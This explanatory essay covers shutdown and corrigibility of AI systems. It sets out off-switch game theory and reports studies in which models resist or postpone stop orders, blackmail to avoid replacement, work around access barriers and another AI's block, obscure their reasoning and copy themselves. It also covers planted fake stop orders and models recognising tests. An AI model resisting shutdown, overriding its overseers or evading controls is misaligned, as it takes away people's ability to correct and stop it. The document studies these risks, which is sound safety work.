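Waiting is worthwhile only because her decision depends on *U*. If the robot's power failed at random, say because of lightning, the robot would learn nothing about the action from the failures. It would never do better by leaving itself exposed to them than by choosing the better of acting and stopping.

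### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought some robots shouldn't defer. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure that it should drive there safely. If something were wrong with its driving, the toddler probably wouldn't understand the problem, let alone respond well, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. The argument is about the toddler's judgement, and they note that it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

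They also worked out how the robot's uncertainty trades off against the person's mistakes. If the robot's guesses about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′(*U*) is how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions follow the action's value closely. The second is the loss from letting her overrule a robot that already has a strong opinion.

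A simpler, invented example shows where the balance lies. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person. The system thinks it is good with probability *p*, which is more than one half. The person judges it correctly with probability *q*, whether it is good or bad. If the system acts, it expects

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1).

If it waits, she will allow a good action with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*, so it expects

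10*pq* − 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 10(*p* + *q* − 1).

Waiting is better by 10(*q* − *p*), so the system defers only if *q* is greater than *p*, meaning that she is more likely than the system to be right about this action. The table shows what happens when she is right 80% of the time.

| System's confidence (*p*) | Expected value of waiting | Expected value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 |
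| 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 9 |

At 0.95, the system would not change its mind even if she said no. The chance that the action is good after she has rejected it is

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83,

so she has more likely made a mistake than the system has. At 0.6, her rejection lowers the chance to about 0.27, and the system has good reason to stop.

This is why Neth distinguishes learning from deferring. A system loses nothing by listening to free advice if it can still do as it likes afterwards. Deferring means giving up that freedom, so a system can expect to benefit from a person's opinion and still expect to do worse if she can switch it off. In the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure, Rob stops deferring once Alice's answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, whether because Rob misheard her or because she was lying or deceiving herself. Neth adds that for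 any error rate above zero, a system like Rob would stop deferring if it were confident enough.

### Higher stakes

The equal gains and losses in the invented example make the system more willing to act than it would often be in practice. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human error. They found that it depends on only five numbers:

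- the probability that the action is good
- its average value if it is good
- its average value if it is bad
- the probability that the person decides correctly if it is good
- the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad

Deferring is therefore better than acting when the harm we expect the person to stop is greater than the benefit we expect her to block.

Suppose the system is 95% sure and the person is right 80% of the time, as before, but a bad action is now worth −100 instead of −10. Asking is worth 6.6 on average and acting without asking is worth 4.5, so the system asks. It would act without asking only if it were more than about 97.6% sure. An agent could therefore close an old login without asking but ask before deleting the backups, even if it was equally confident about both.

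The last two of the five numbers correspond to a reviewer's catch rate and her false alarms. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, 100 of them dangerous, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate stopped 90 dangerous plans and wrongly rejected 495 safe ones. Imagine a system that tries to do what is best for the company and knows these figures, but can't tell which plans are dangerous. It would submit its plans for review if a dangerous plan did more than 5.5 times as much harm as a safe one did good. With a catch rate of 20% and the same false alarms, a dangerous plan would have to do nearly 25 times as much harm as a safe one did good.

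High stakes give an agent reason to defer only up to a point. If the agent becomes 99% sure of its judgement while the person is still right 80% of the time, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting about 7.7, even with a possible loss of 100. A more capable system will probably be this confident about more of its actions, and experiments give little reason to expect people's accuracy to keep pace.

### When each side knows something

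In the original game, the person knows everything that the robot knows, as well as her own preferences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the system has private information too. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

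| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is for crashing the computer. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always waits, its request tells her nothing about the code. Her best choice is to refuse if she has version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is +2. This is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. She can then infer from the request that the code is new, and she refuses it on version 1.0. The average is now

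(3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4.

This is the best the two can do together without exchanging messages, although the assistant sometimes runs code that she would have stopped. The assistant does better by sometimes acting without her permission, even though she judges perfectly given what she knows and the assistant has exactly the same goals as she does.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows nothing relevant that the system doesn't, there is a best joint policy in which the system never waits for her, even if neither of them knows everything. Conversely, if the system's information adds nothing to hers, it can always wait. A system could therefore know far more about computers than the head of IT and still have a reason to ask her. For example, she may know that auditors are coming next week and will want to see last year's files. If she tells the system everything she knows that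 bears on the decision, including the audit, it no longer has this reason to defer.

A system becomes more deferential if the person gets all the information the system has, but giving her only some of it can make the system less deferential. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the example, in which the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the assistant has code of type A or type B.

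| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask before running the code. She agrees if she has version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, so this policy is worth 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. That policy is worth 4/3.

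With the full number (1.0 or 1.1), she can give better answers about code B, refusing it on 1.0 and allowing it on 1.1. Those answers are wrong for code A, which is slightly useful on 1.0 and harmful on 1.1. If the assistant asked her about both types, she couldn't tell which one it had, and would answer as if it had code B because more is at stake with that code. The assistant therefore does better not to ask her about code A.

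It would solve the problem if the assistant could tell her which code it has. In the first example, she could then always choose correctly, for an average payoff of 2. More generally, a system that can tell her everything it knows can always defer without loss. But she has to understand and use what it tells her, and a system that has compared ten thousand network plans can't easily pass on everything it has learned. Partial communication doesn't reliably help. Garber and colleagues construct cases where allowing the system one more possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

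These results depend partly on coordination, since the person infers something from the fact that the system asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores this clue, a case they think may be more realistic. Giving her more information can again make the system defer less, and can even lower the payoff she and the system share. The system could then have a reason to keep her less informed.

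### The price of a question

Asking carries no penalty in the games above, but at work it takes somebody's time and may delay the job. In the invented example with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.8, asking is better by 2 points. If asking delays the work by an afternoon, a delay that loses 3 points, the system should act without asking. If approval fatigue lowers *q* below *p*, even a well-meaning agent has a reason to stop asking.

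Newer versions of the game include such costs. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The original off-switch game is the special case with one decision, in which the person always checks when asked and can only permit the action or shut the system down. In the 2025 version, the system's reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned and doesn't have to depend on uncertainty about the person's values.

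*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides and separate costs for asking and overseeing. In its simple off-switch case, the person should check only when what she knows could change the decision. The system can distinguish two situations and should ask in at most one of them, partly because if it asked in both, she could not learn from the request which one it was in.

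### Keeping a system uncertain

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that making a system as uncertain as possible, so that it defers, would make it less useful. A robot with no idea what a person wants can't work out what to propose to her. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but eventually lowered its value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the robot's only source of information in their game is the person's decision. If it could learn about her preferences elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed, and then decide for itself.

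*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) builds this learning into the game. The person first tells the robot which option she prefers in each of a series of pairs, such as risotto with more or less butter. The robot uses her answers to estimate how much she likes each option, then decides whether to replace her usual choice with a new one, keep it, or defer to her. She sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when choosing between options she likes about equally.

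A robot with no uncertainty about a person's preferences will provably never defer to her if she makes mistakes in judgment. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for the robot to defer to such a person, though it may not be enough. If sending messages uses time or other resources, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to somebody who judges perfectly, because it would spend them on getting an answer it already has.

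Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect comparisons. A method that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Three methods that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes deferred, and they made fairly similar decisions. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't build AI systems with methods that ignore uncertainty. The simulations support this for robots that calculate the best choice from such estimates, but they don't show how to give a language model the right amount of uncertainty about what people want.

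Neth doubts that uncertainty would reliably make a system value learning. The usual proof that free information can't hurt assumes an agent that maximises its average payoff and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to learn something, because the evidence could mislead it. Updating correctly also takes so much computation that real systems would have to approximate it, and a sensible system would allow for the chance that its updating might fail. Developers might want a system to be cautious about bad outcomes or realistic about its own limits, but either trait could weaken the guarantee that it will defer.

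Neth describes the choice of assumptions as a dilemma. Researchers can prove that a system will defer if they make strong assumptions about how it reasons, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions. They can't prove much from weaker ones. Neth also notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. The games are therefore more useful for finding flaws in a proposed design than for predicting what today's systems will do.

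### Wrong about what people value

A system that acts without asking can still serve the person well. In Garber and colleagues' model, the person and the system share the same payoff, so she too is better off with an average of 7/4 than with 1. In the invented example, a person whose system really is right 95% of the time gets 9 if it acts and 7.5 if it waits for her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) likewise argues that a blindly obedient system gives up the chance to do better than people can. But Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what the person cares about.

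A system may also be overconfident. Suppose it thinks it is right 95% of the time but is actually right 60% of the time, while the person is right 80% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 7.5, so it acts, but acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 4. The system is trying to help her, and its reasoning would be correct if its confidence were justified, but it ignores her judgment when she most needs it to defer.

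Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game. Its appeal was that developers wouldn't have to specify human values correctly, because an uncertain system would let people correct it. But once the system allows for human mistakes, whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, and these may be just as hard to specify correctly. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A system confident enough that people would accept this could go ahead without asking.

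The mistake can also be in how the system represents people's values. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a single wrong sign. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a system serves a person's goals and learns them from her behaviour. In Carey's example:

1. A safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her values. She knows which, and the system can learn it from her orders.
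2. In 90% of cases, the system represents her values correctly. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.
3. A faulty system expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever she orders. If it learns that she has the values that make the action harmful, it expects 54 and has even more reason to go ahead.

The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off not using the system. Giving her a shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because a faulty system estimates that shutting down would leave her much worse off.

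The network agent could have a similar fault if it counted the storage saved by deleting files but ignored the files' value. If the head of IT told it that the old backups were very large, intending to warn it that they held years of irreplaceable work, the agent would be more likely to delete them.

Developers could test whether the system understands people before letting it overrule them. Carey discusses a proposal under which the system obeys for a trial period and checks how well it predicts the person's orders. If it predicts them well, it starts using its own judgement; otherwise it keeps obeying. This would catch some errors, but not those that affect the test itself. For example, if an agent's software records archiving a file and deleting it as the same action, the agent could watch technicians archive files for a month, predict every decision correctly, and then start deleting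 files.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* finds that a robot obeys less than it should if its model of the person leaves out something she cares about. If the model instead includes things that don't matter to her, the robot obeys more, and can still do better for her than one that always obeys. Developers who are unsure what to include should therefore probably include too much, but they may still leave out something nobody has thought of, as with the forgotten payroll script.

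*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether a system's willingness to overrule people is desirable or a flaw. It is desirable in a self-driving car carrying a toddler, which would be less safe if it obeyed the child. Carey argues that it is a flaw because people need a shutdown button most when their other precautions have failed, including the system's model of what they value. A button that works only if that model is right would then fail too.

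Carey shows that hard-coding the system to obey the button helps. The person can then order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the button works, it will, and the expected loss returns. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that can override everything else. The system should have no reason to remove the module and some reason to keep it, even if much of its other programming is wrong. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design. Such a module would also obey the toddler, so developers would have to decide in advance whose orders it accepts.

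## Do current systems stop when told to?

Carey's shutdown module would work whatever goals the rest of the system had. Today's language models instead depend largely on training, and comply with a stop order only if they have learned to. This matters whenever an operator can't end the program that runs the model. Researchers test whether a model complies by giving it a task and ordering it to stop before it has finished.

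### A maths quiz with a shutdown warning

Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, first reported the best-known of these tests in 2025. Schlatter and colleagues published the results in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen models to solve maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they warned each model that fetching the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

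The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they specified that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they said the instruction took priority over all others.

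Thorstad notes that one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the remaining resistance. That is true when the models received the instruction, but without it, o3 and GPT-5 nearly always resisted.

### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, rebuilt the quiz at Google DeepMind to find out why models resisted. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. Their standard for compliance was stricter than Palisade's, because the model had to immediately run the command that would trigger shutdown. Trying to hand in its answers or save its work first counted as a failure.

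| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that it must comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the order comes after the quiz | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish the task the user had set, and that it was unclear to them which instruction took priority. If the models had been pursuing survival for its own sake, the threat of replacement should have made them resist, and finishing the quiz shouldn't have made them comply.

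Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it took the warning for a puzzle. In 33% of its failures under the original instructions, it wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. With advance notice it failed less often, but it raised this possibility in 89% of the failures. One of the researchers compared the quiz to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Players may well assume that the announcement is part of the game.

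A perfect score in 1,000 runs doesn't rule out a failure rate of about 0.3%, since a model that fails that often would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Even in their version of the quiz, Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well.

### Resistance for the sake of the task

Schlatter and colleagues also blamed the unfinished task, as their title shows, so the two groups disagree less than it may seem. Their results count against a general drive to survive, but they fit the argument that an agent will resist being halted because it couldn't then finish its work. A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article made this objection, arguing that the models did follow that reasoning and that a sufficiently explicit order merely outweighed it. Developers can't write such an order for every harmful shortcut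 that a more capable system might find.

One of the researchers replied that a goal a model takes from its instructions is much less worrying than one it carries from task to task. If developers can tell a model that people's orders come first, and it reliably obeys, they can prevent the worst outcomes fairly easily. This is a good reason to be less alarmed by the quiz, but it assumes that future models will give that instruction the same weight.

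Someone also has to think of including the sentence about being halted beforehand. If a company tells its agent to finish the network by Monday and says nothing about being halted, its instructions have the same gap as those in the original quiz. The company can close this gap with little effort, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda warn that users can't easily specify what a model should do in every situation it may meet.

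Unclear instructions don't explain every result from 2025. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail in 84 percent* describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4, playing an office assistant, learned that it would soon be replaced and tried to prevent this through blackmail in 84% of runs. In related experiments, Anthropic found that most models still did so when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the causes were a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. The scenario was contrived, so the 84% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

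### Orders to stop during coding work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on more ordinary work. Their method turns a record of an agent at work into a shutdown test:

1. Take a recorded session and cut it off at some point.
2. Insert an order to stop.
3. Show the model everything up to that point and record its reply.

The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask to have the order's digital signature checked. Its instructions already included a short code identifying the trusted operator's key, so a successful check showed that the order was genuine.

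The researchers used 50 sessions from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains faults in real software for a model to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains developers' recorded conversations with coding agents. The researchers tested seven models with six wordings of the order at ten points in each session, making 63,000 tests in total. The table shows how often models postponed, refused or tried to carry on working.

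| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are far lower than those from the maths quiz, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Every order here was an instruction to stop, whereas the quiz at first included only a warning that a shutdown was coming.

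The table also leaves out replies that contained neither a decision nor any work, such as empty or garbled ones. If only a clear decision to stop counts as obeying, the models obeyed 96.8% of orders on SWE-bench, 90.3% on Terminal-Bench and 96.7% on SWE-chat. Fable 5 never disobeyed on Terminal-Bench by the researchers' definition, but it gave no clear decision 6.1% of the time. Some of the unclear replies may be decisions to stop written in the wrong format, but an operator would still have to find out whether the agent had stopped.

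Even low rates of disobedience matter to a company running many agents. If it told 1,000 agents to stop and 3.6% disobeyed, 36 would still be running or waiting to resume. A second order might stop most of them, but Biyani and colleagues sent only one. They also blocked the agents' commands, so the tests measure what a model tried to do, not whether a running program ended.

### Wording and timing

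Models disobeyed least when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work, at rates between 0.3% and 1.1% in the three settings. This fits the explanation from the maths quiz, since an agent has no reason to finish a cancelled task. On Terminal-Bench, disobedience rose to 6.1% when the reason given was an emergency elsewhere in the company, and to 6.4% when the order came from an automatic scheduler.

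Another order told the model that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop at once. In one case, Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The company's operator could likewise lead the network agent to hurry instead of stopping by telling it that time is short.

Disobedience also changed as the work progressed, but not in the same direction for every model. DeepSeek disobeyed 1.6% of orders in the first tenth of a SWE-bench session and 6.1% in the last tenth. Replies that the work was nearly finished also became more common towards the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it called fewer of the later orders suspicious.

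Some apparent disobedience was probably confusion. On SWE-chat, Qwen disobeyed 18.2% of plain orders to stop, its highest rate there. But across all models, in 46% of the classified failures with this wording, the model said it accepted the order but chose the option to postpone. An operator could probably clear this up with one more message. On the two benchmarks, however, most of the disobedient models simply issued more commands, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

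### Refusing an order known to be genuine

Some models verified from the signature that the order was genuine and still didn't stop. Kimi, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of disobedience came after a successful check, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench.

The 60.8% sounds worse than it is, because models checked most orders on SWE-chat, including those they obeyed. The published figures imply these rates of disobedience:

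| | After a successful check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Across all three settings, the models refused roughly 300 times after about 40,000 successful checks, or fewer than one in 100. The difference between the columns doesn't prove that checking made the models more obedient, because they chose whether to check, and a model that was going to obey anyway may have been more likely to check. But the refusals after successful checks show that doubts about who sent the order can't explain all of the disobedience.

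### Planted orders

An agent that obeys every order to stop is easy to sabotage. Suppose somebody leaves a note in one of the company's files claiming that a human overseer has ordered an emergency halt. If the network agent reads the note after step 87 and stops, the company has lost its old backups and hasn't tested the new ones.

Biyani and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench by hiding such an order in files and query results. They ran these tests without the signature check and compared the planted orders with genuine ones that also had no signature. The planted orders all used the same wording, so the table shows how often the models disobeyed genuine orders both overall and with that wording.

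| Model | Genuine orders disobeyed, all wordings | Genuine orders disobeyed, same wording | Planted orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

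Biyani and colleagues describe a trade-off between ignoring genuine orders and obeying planted ones. The models that obeyed genuine orders most readily also tended to obey planted ones, while Qwen ignored all the planted orders and nearly half the genuine ones.

The trade-off looks milder when genuine and planted orders have the same wording. In that case, Fable 5 obeyed 96% of genuine orders and only one of the 32 planted ones. It must have told them apart by something other than wording, presumably where the order appeared. Each model received 50 genuine orders and 32 planted ones, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a model can evidently be good at both obeying genuine orders and disregarding planted ones.

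A signature gives the model a better way to tell genuine orders from planted ones. Adding a signature check lowered the share of genuine Terminal-Bench orders that didn't produce a clear stop, from about 17% to about 10%. For DeepSeek, however, the share rose from 6.7% to 28.5%, perhaps because the extra rules made it harder to reply in the right format. The planted orders appeared only in runs without the check, so those runs don't show how many of the 26 orders Gemini would have rejected with it.

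### More capable models

The most capable models resisted most in the maths quiz, but the newer results don't continue that pattern. Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models a plain order to stop, without signatures, once in each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. The small Qwen 3.5 9B disobeyed 78% of the time, while the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, disobeying 44% of the time. More capable models therefore don't necessarily resist more, at least on tasks like these. But with only 50 tests, a model that disobeyed 6% of orders would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing them all.

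A model that obeys an order to stop may still work around other limits. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed nearly every order to stop in ShutdownMod, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Sol met a barrier such as a refusal of access, it looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. When a second AI system had blocked a risky action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none. An operator who revokes an agent's access instead of ordering it to stop is relying on the agent to accept a barrier, which Sol did much less reliably than it obeyed orders to stop. The barrier tests were mostly low-stakes tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and OpenAI cautions that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

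### Reasons and recognition

The reasons a model gives for carrying on may not be the real ones. In 38.6% of disobedient replies on Terminal-Bench, the model called the order suspicious, but few of those models used the signature check that could have verified the order. On SWE-bench, just over half of disobedient replies gave no reason. Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there.

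Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't say so. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's assessment of a later model underestimates this ability. A model that recognises a test might obey because it expects somebody to grade its obedience, or carry on because it thinks the order is a puzzle, as Gemini sometimes seems to have done.

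Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to rate how likely each session was to be a test, from 0 to 1. Sessions from the two benchmarks averaged 0.95 and 0.98, and those from SWE-chat averaged 0.79. Genuine sessions from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so SWE-chat looked about as realistic to these judges as real use. But the same SWE-chat sessions averaged 0.43 without the order to stop and the model's reply. An order to stop may make a session look like a test, and researchers studying such orders can't easily avoid this. The judges' scores also don't show whether the models being tested recognised that they were in a test.

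### When more is at stake

ShutdownMod measures only what an agent does after it is ordered to shut down. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that had persuaded its operator never to give the order would get a perfect score. They also tested agents one at a time, and only with goals given in their instructions. Other researchers have begun to study "peer preservation", in which a model protects another model from shutdown.

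None of the models had much to gain by carrying on. At most they could finish a quiz, fix a fault in a program or, in Anthropic's scenario, keep a fictional office job. An agent that values finishing a task at 1 and obeying an order to stop at 5 will obey in every test of this kind. If it later has a goal that it values at 100 and can reach only by carrying on, it will disobey. Thousands of tests on small tasks would not distinguish this agent from one that always obeys.

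## What does switching off a deployed system involve?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop it without the model's cooperation, because engineers can end the programs that run it. But the developer of a widely used model may have thousands of copies to stop, in data centres on several continents, and customers may have given agents that use those copies access to their files, email and bank accounts.

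### Stopping every copy

The core of a language model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer loads the weights onto servers with specialised chips, and each loaded copy can serve many customers. Suppose the company's network agent uses such a model. A program on the company's own computers sends the model a record of the work so far, the model returns the next command, and the program carries it out. Each request can go to a different copy, perhaps in a different country.

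To take the model out of service everywhere, the developer's staff have to

1. establish that the order comes from someone entitled to give it;
2. refuse new requests to the model;
3. end the requests in progress and shut down every copy, including modified versions and copies at cloud companies that resell access;
4. stop the programs that carry out the model's commands, or get customers to stop theirs, and cancel the passwords and keys those programs use;
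5. check that nothing is still running;
6. keep the model from starting again.

Getting permission to switch off a system can take longer than all the engineering. If the engineer on duty needs approval from a chief executive who is asleep, the system keeps running until the executive responds. If any employee can stop the service, so can an attacker who steals one employee's login. A developer could let any engineer on duty stop the model but require two people to restart it. A mistaken shutdown would then interrupt the service for some hours, but that is usually better than leaving a dangerous system running while the engineer waits for a second person's approval.

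A developer can quickly refuse new requests to a hosted model, because they all pass through a few gateways. This also stops an agent that has broken into somebody else's computer from making further decisions, even if the developer doesn't know where it is, because the agent still needs the hosted model to choose its next command.

Finding every copy is harder. Suppose a developer runs 4,800 copies and each has a 0.1% chance of missing the order to stop. On average about five copies keep running, and the chance that all of them stop is below 1%. If the failures were random, sending the order again would almost certainly stop the rest, but it wouldn't help with a copy missing from the developer's list. OpenAI found one more version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack four days after it stopped all use of the main one.

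A stopped model may also restart without anyone intending it. Data-centre software commonly restarts programs that end unexpectedly, because this is normally the right response to a crash. If an engineer ends the copies one at a time, the software may start them again. To keep them off, she has to set the number of copies that should run to zero, then prevent scheduled jobs and other staff from changing it back. Deleting the weights would be more final, but would also destroy evidence about what went wrong.

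Some customers' programs can cause a similar problem by switching to a second model when the first doesn't respond. The network agent might then continue from step 88 with the second model choosing the commands.

### What carries on afterwards

Suppose step 87 is a single command to the storage system to delete the old backups, and the deletion takes two hours. If the operator halts the agent after ten minutes, the deletion continues, because the storage system already has the command and carries it out without the agent. To stop the deletion, the operator has to know about it and cancel it on the storage system itself.

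The agent may also have scheduled a program that will run on Saturday even if the model no longer exists by then. If the agent has sent a payment, the bank might be able to recall it. If it has emailed the night technician telling him to ignore tonight's alarms, and he has read the message, somebody has to reach him with a correction. The operator therefore needs a reliable record of everything the agent has done, kept where the agent can't change it.

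Whoever switches off an agent has to choose what to stop first. Cancelling its passwords and keys is the fastest way to prevent further harm, but the agent then can't finish or reverse a half-made change. A good shutdown procedure lists the points where the work can safely stop, and what people should do by hand if they have to stop it elsewhere.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off by refusing requests. The developer can withdraw the licence and ask websites and cloud companies to remove their copies, but it can't recall the files people have already saved. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when asked. The other 1,000 still have it and can make more copies, and people who want to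 misuse the model are unlikely to have deleted it.

Hardware limits this somewhat. The largest models need servers that few people own, so a government could reach many of the remaining users through the companies that rent out such servers. It could not reach people this way if they run a small model on their own laptop.

One advantage of published weights is that a company can run the model on its own server, where the operator can stop it completely by cutting the power, without the developer's help. A hospital with its own copy can also keep working if the developer suspends its hosted service. But once the weights are published, nobody can switch off every copy.

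Stolen weights are just as hard to recall. Semafor reports that people have already caught models trying to copy themselves across the internet. Such a copy would still need suitable servers to run on, but the developer's shutdown procedure would not stop it.

### The price of pressing the button

*Can't we just unplug it?* lists dependence on a system as one of the things that make it hard to switch off. Each customer who builds a model into daily work adds to the disruption that stopping it would cause.

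Suppose each day a model is off costs its developer £20 million in revenue and its customers £30 million. If running it for another day might cause £1 billion of harm, a one-day pause is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is above 5% (50/1,000). But if the developer would have to pay only £100 million of the damage and ignores its customers' losses, it has a financial reason to pause only when the chance is above 20% (20/100). Concern for its reputation would make it more willing to pause, though fear of losing customers to a rival might make it less willing.

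A pause costs less if customers have a backup. If they could switch to another system and lose only £5 million a day, the pause would be worthwhile at 2.5% instead of 5%. But the backup has to last as long as the interruption. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lasted roughly 18 days, and an interruption that long, starting on a random day, has about a 60% chance of including a monthly payday. A company that used one model to run its payroll would need a second way of paying people, and somebody who still knew how to use it.

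TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a government power to make developers slow or stop their models also raises concerns about continuity for the firms that use them. A hospital that relies on a model can't simply go without it until an investigation finishes. The more users like this a model has, the stronger the evidence officials will want before they stop it, and gathering that evidence takes time.

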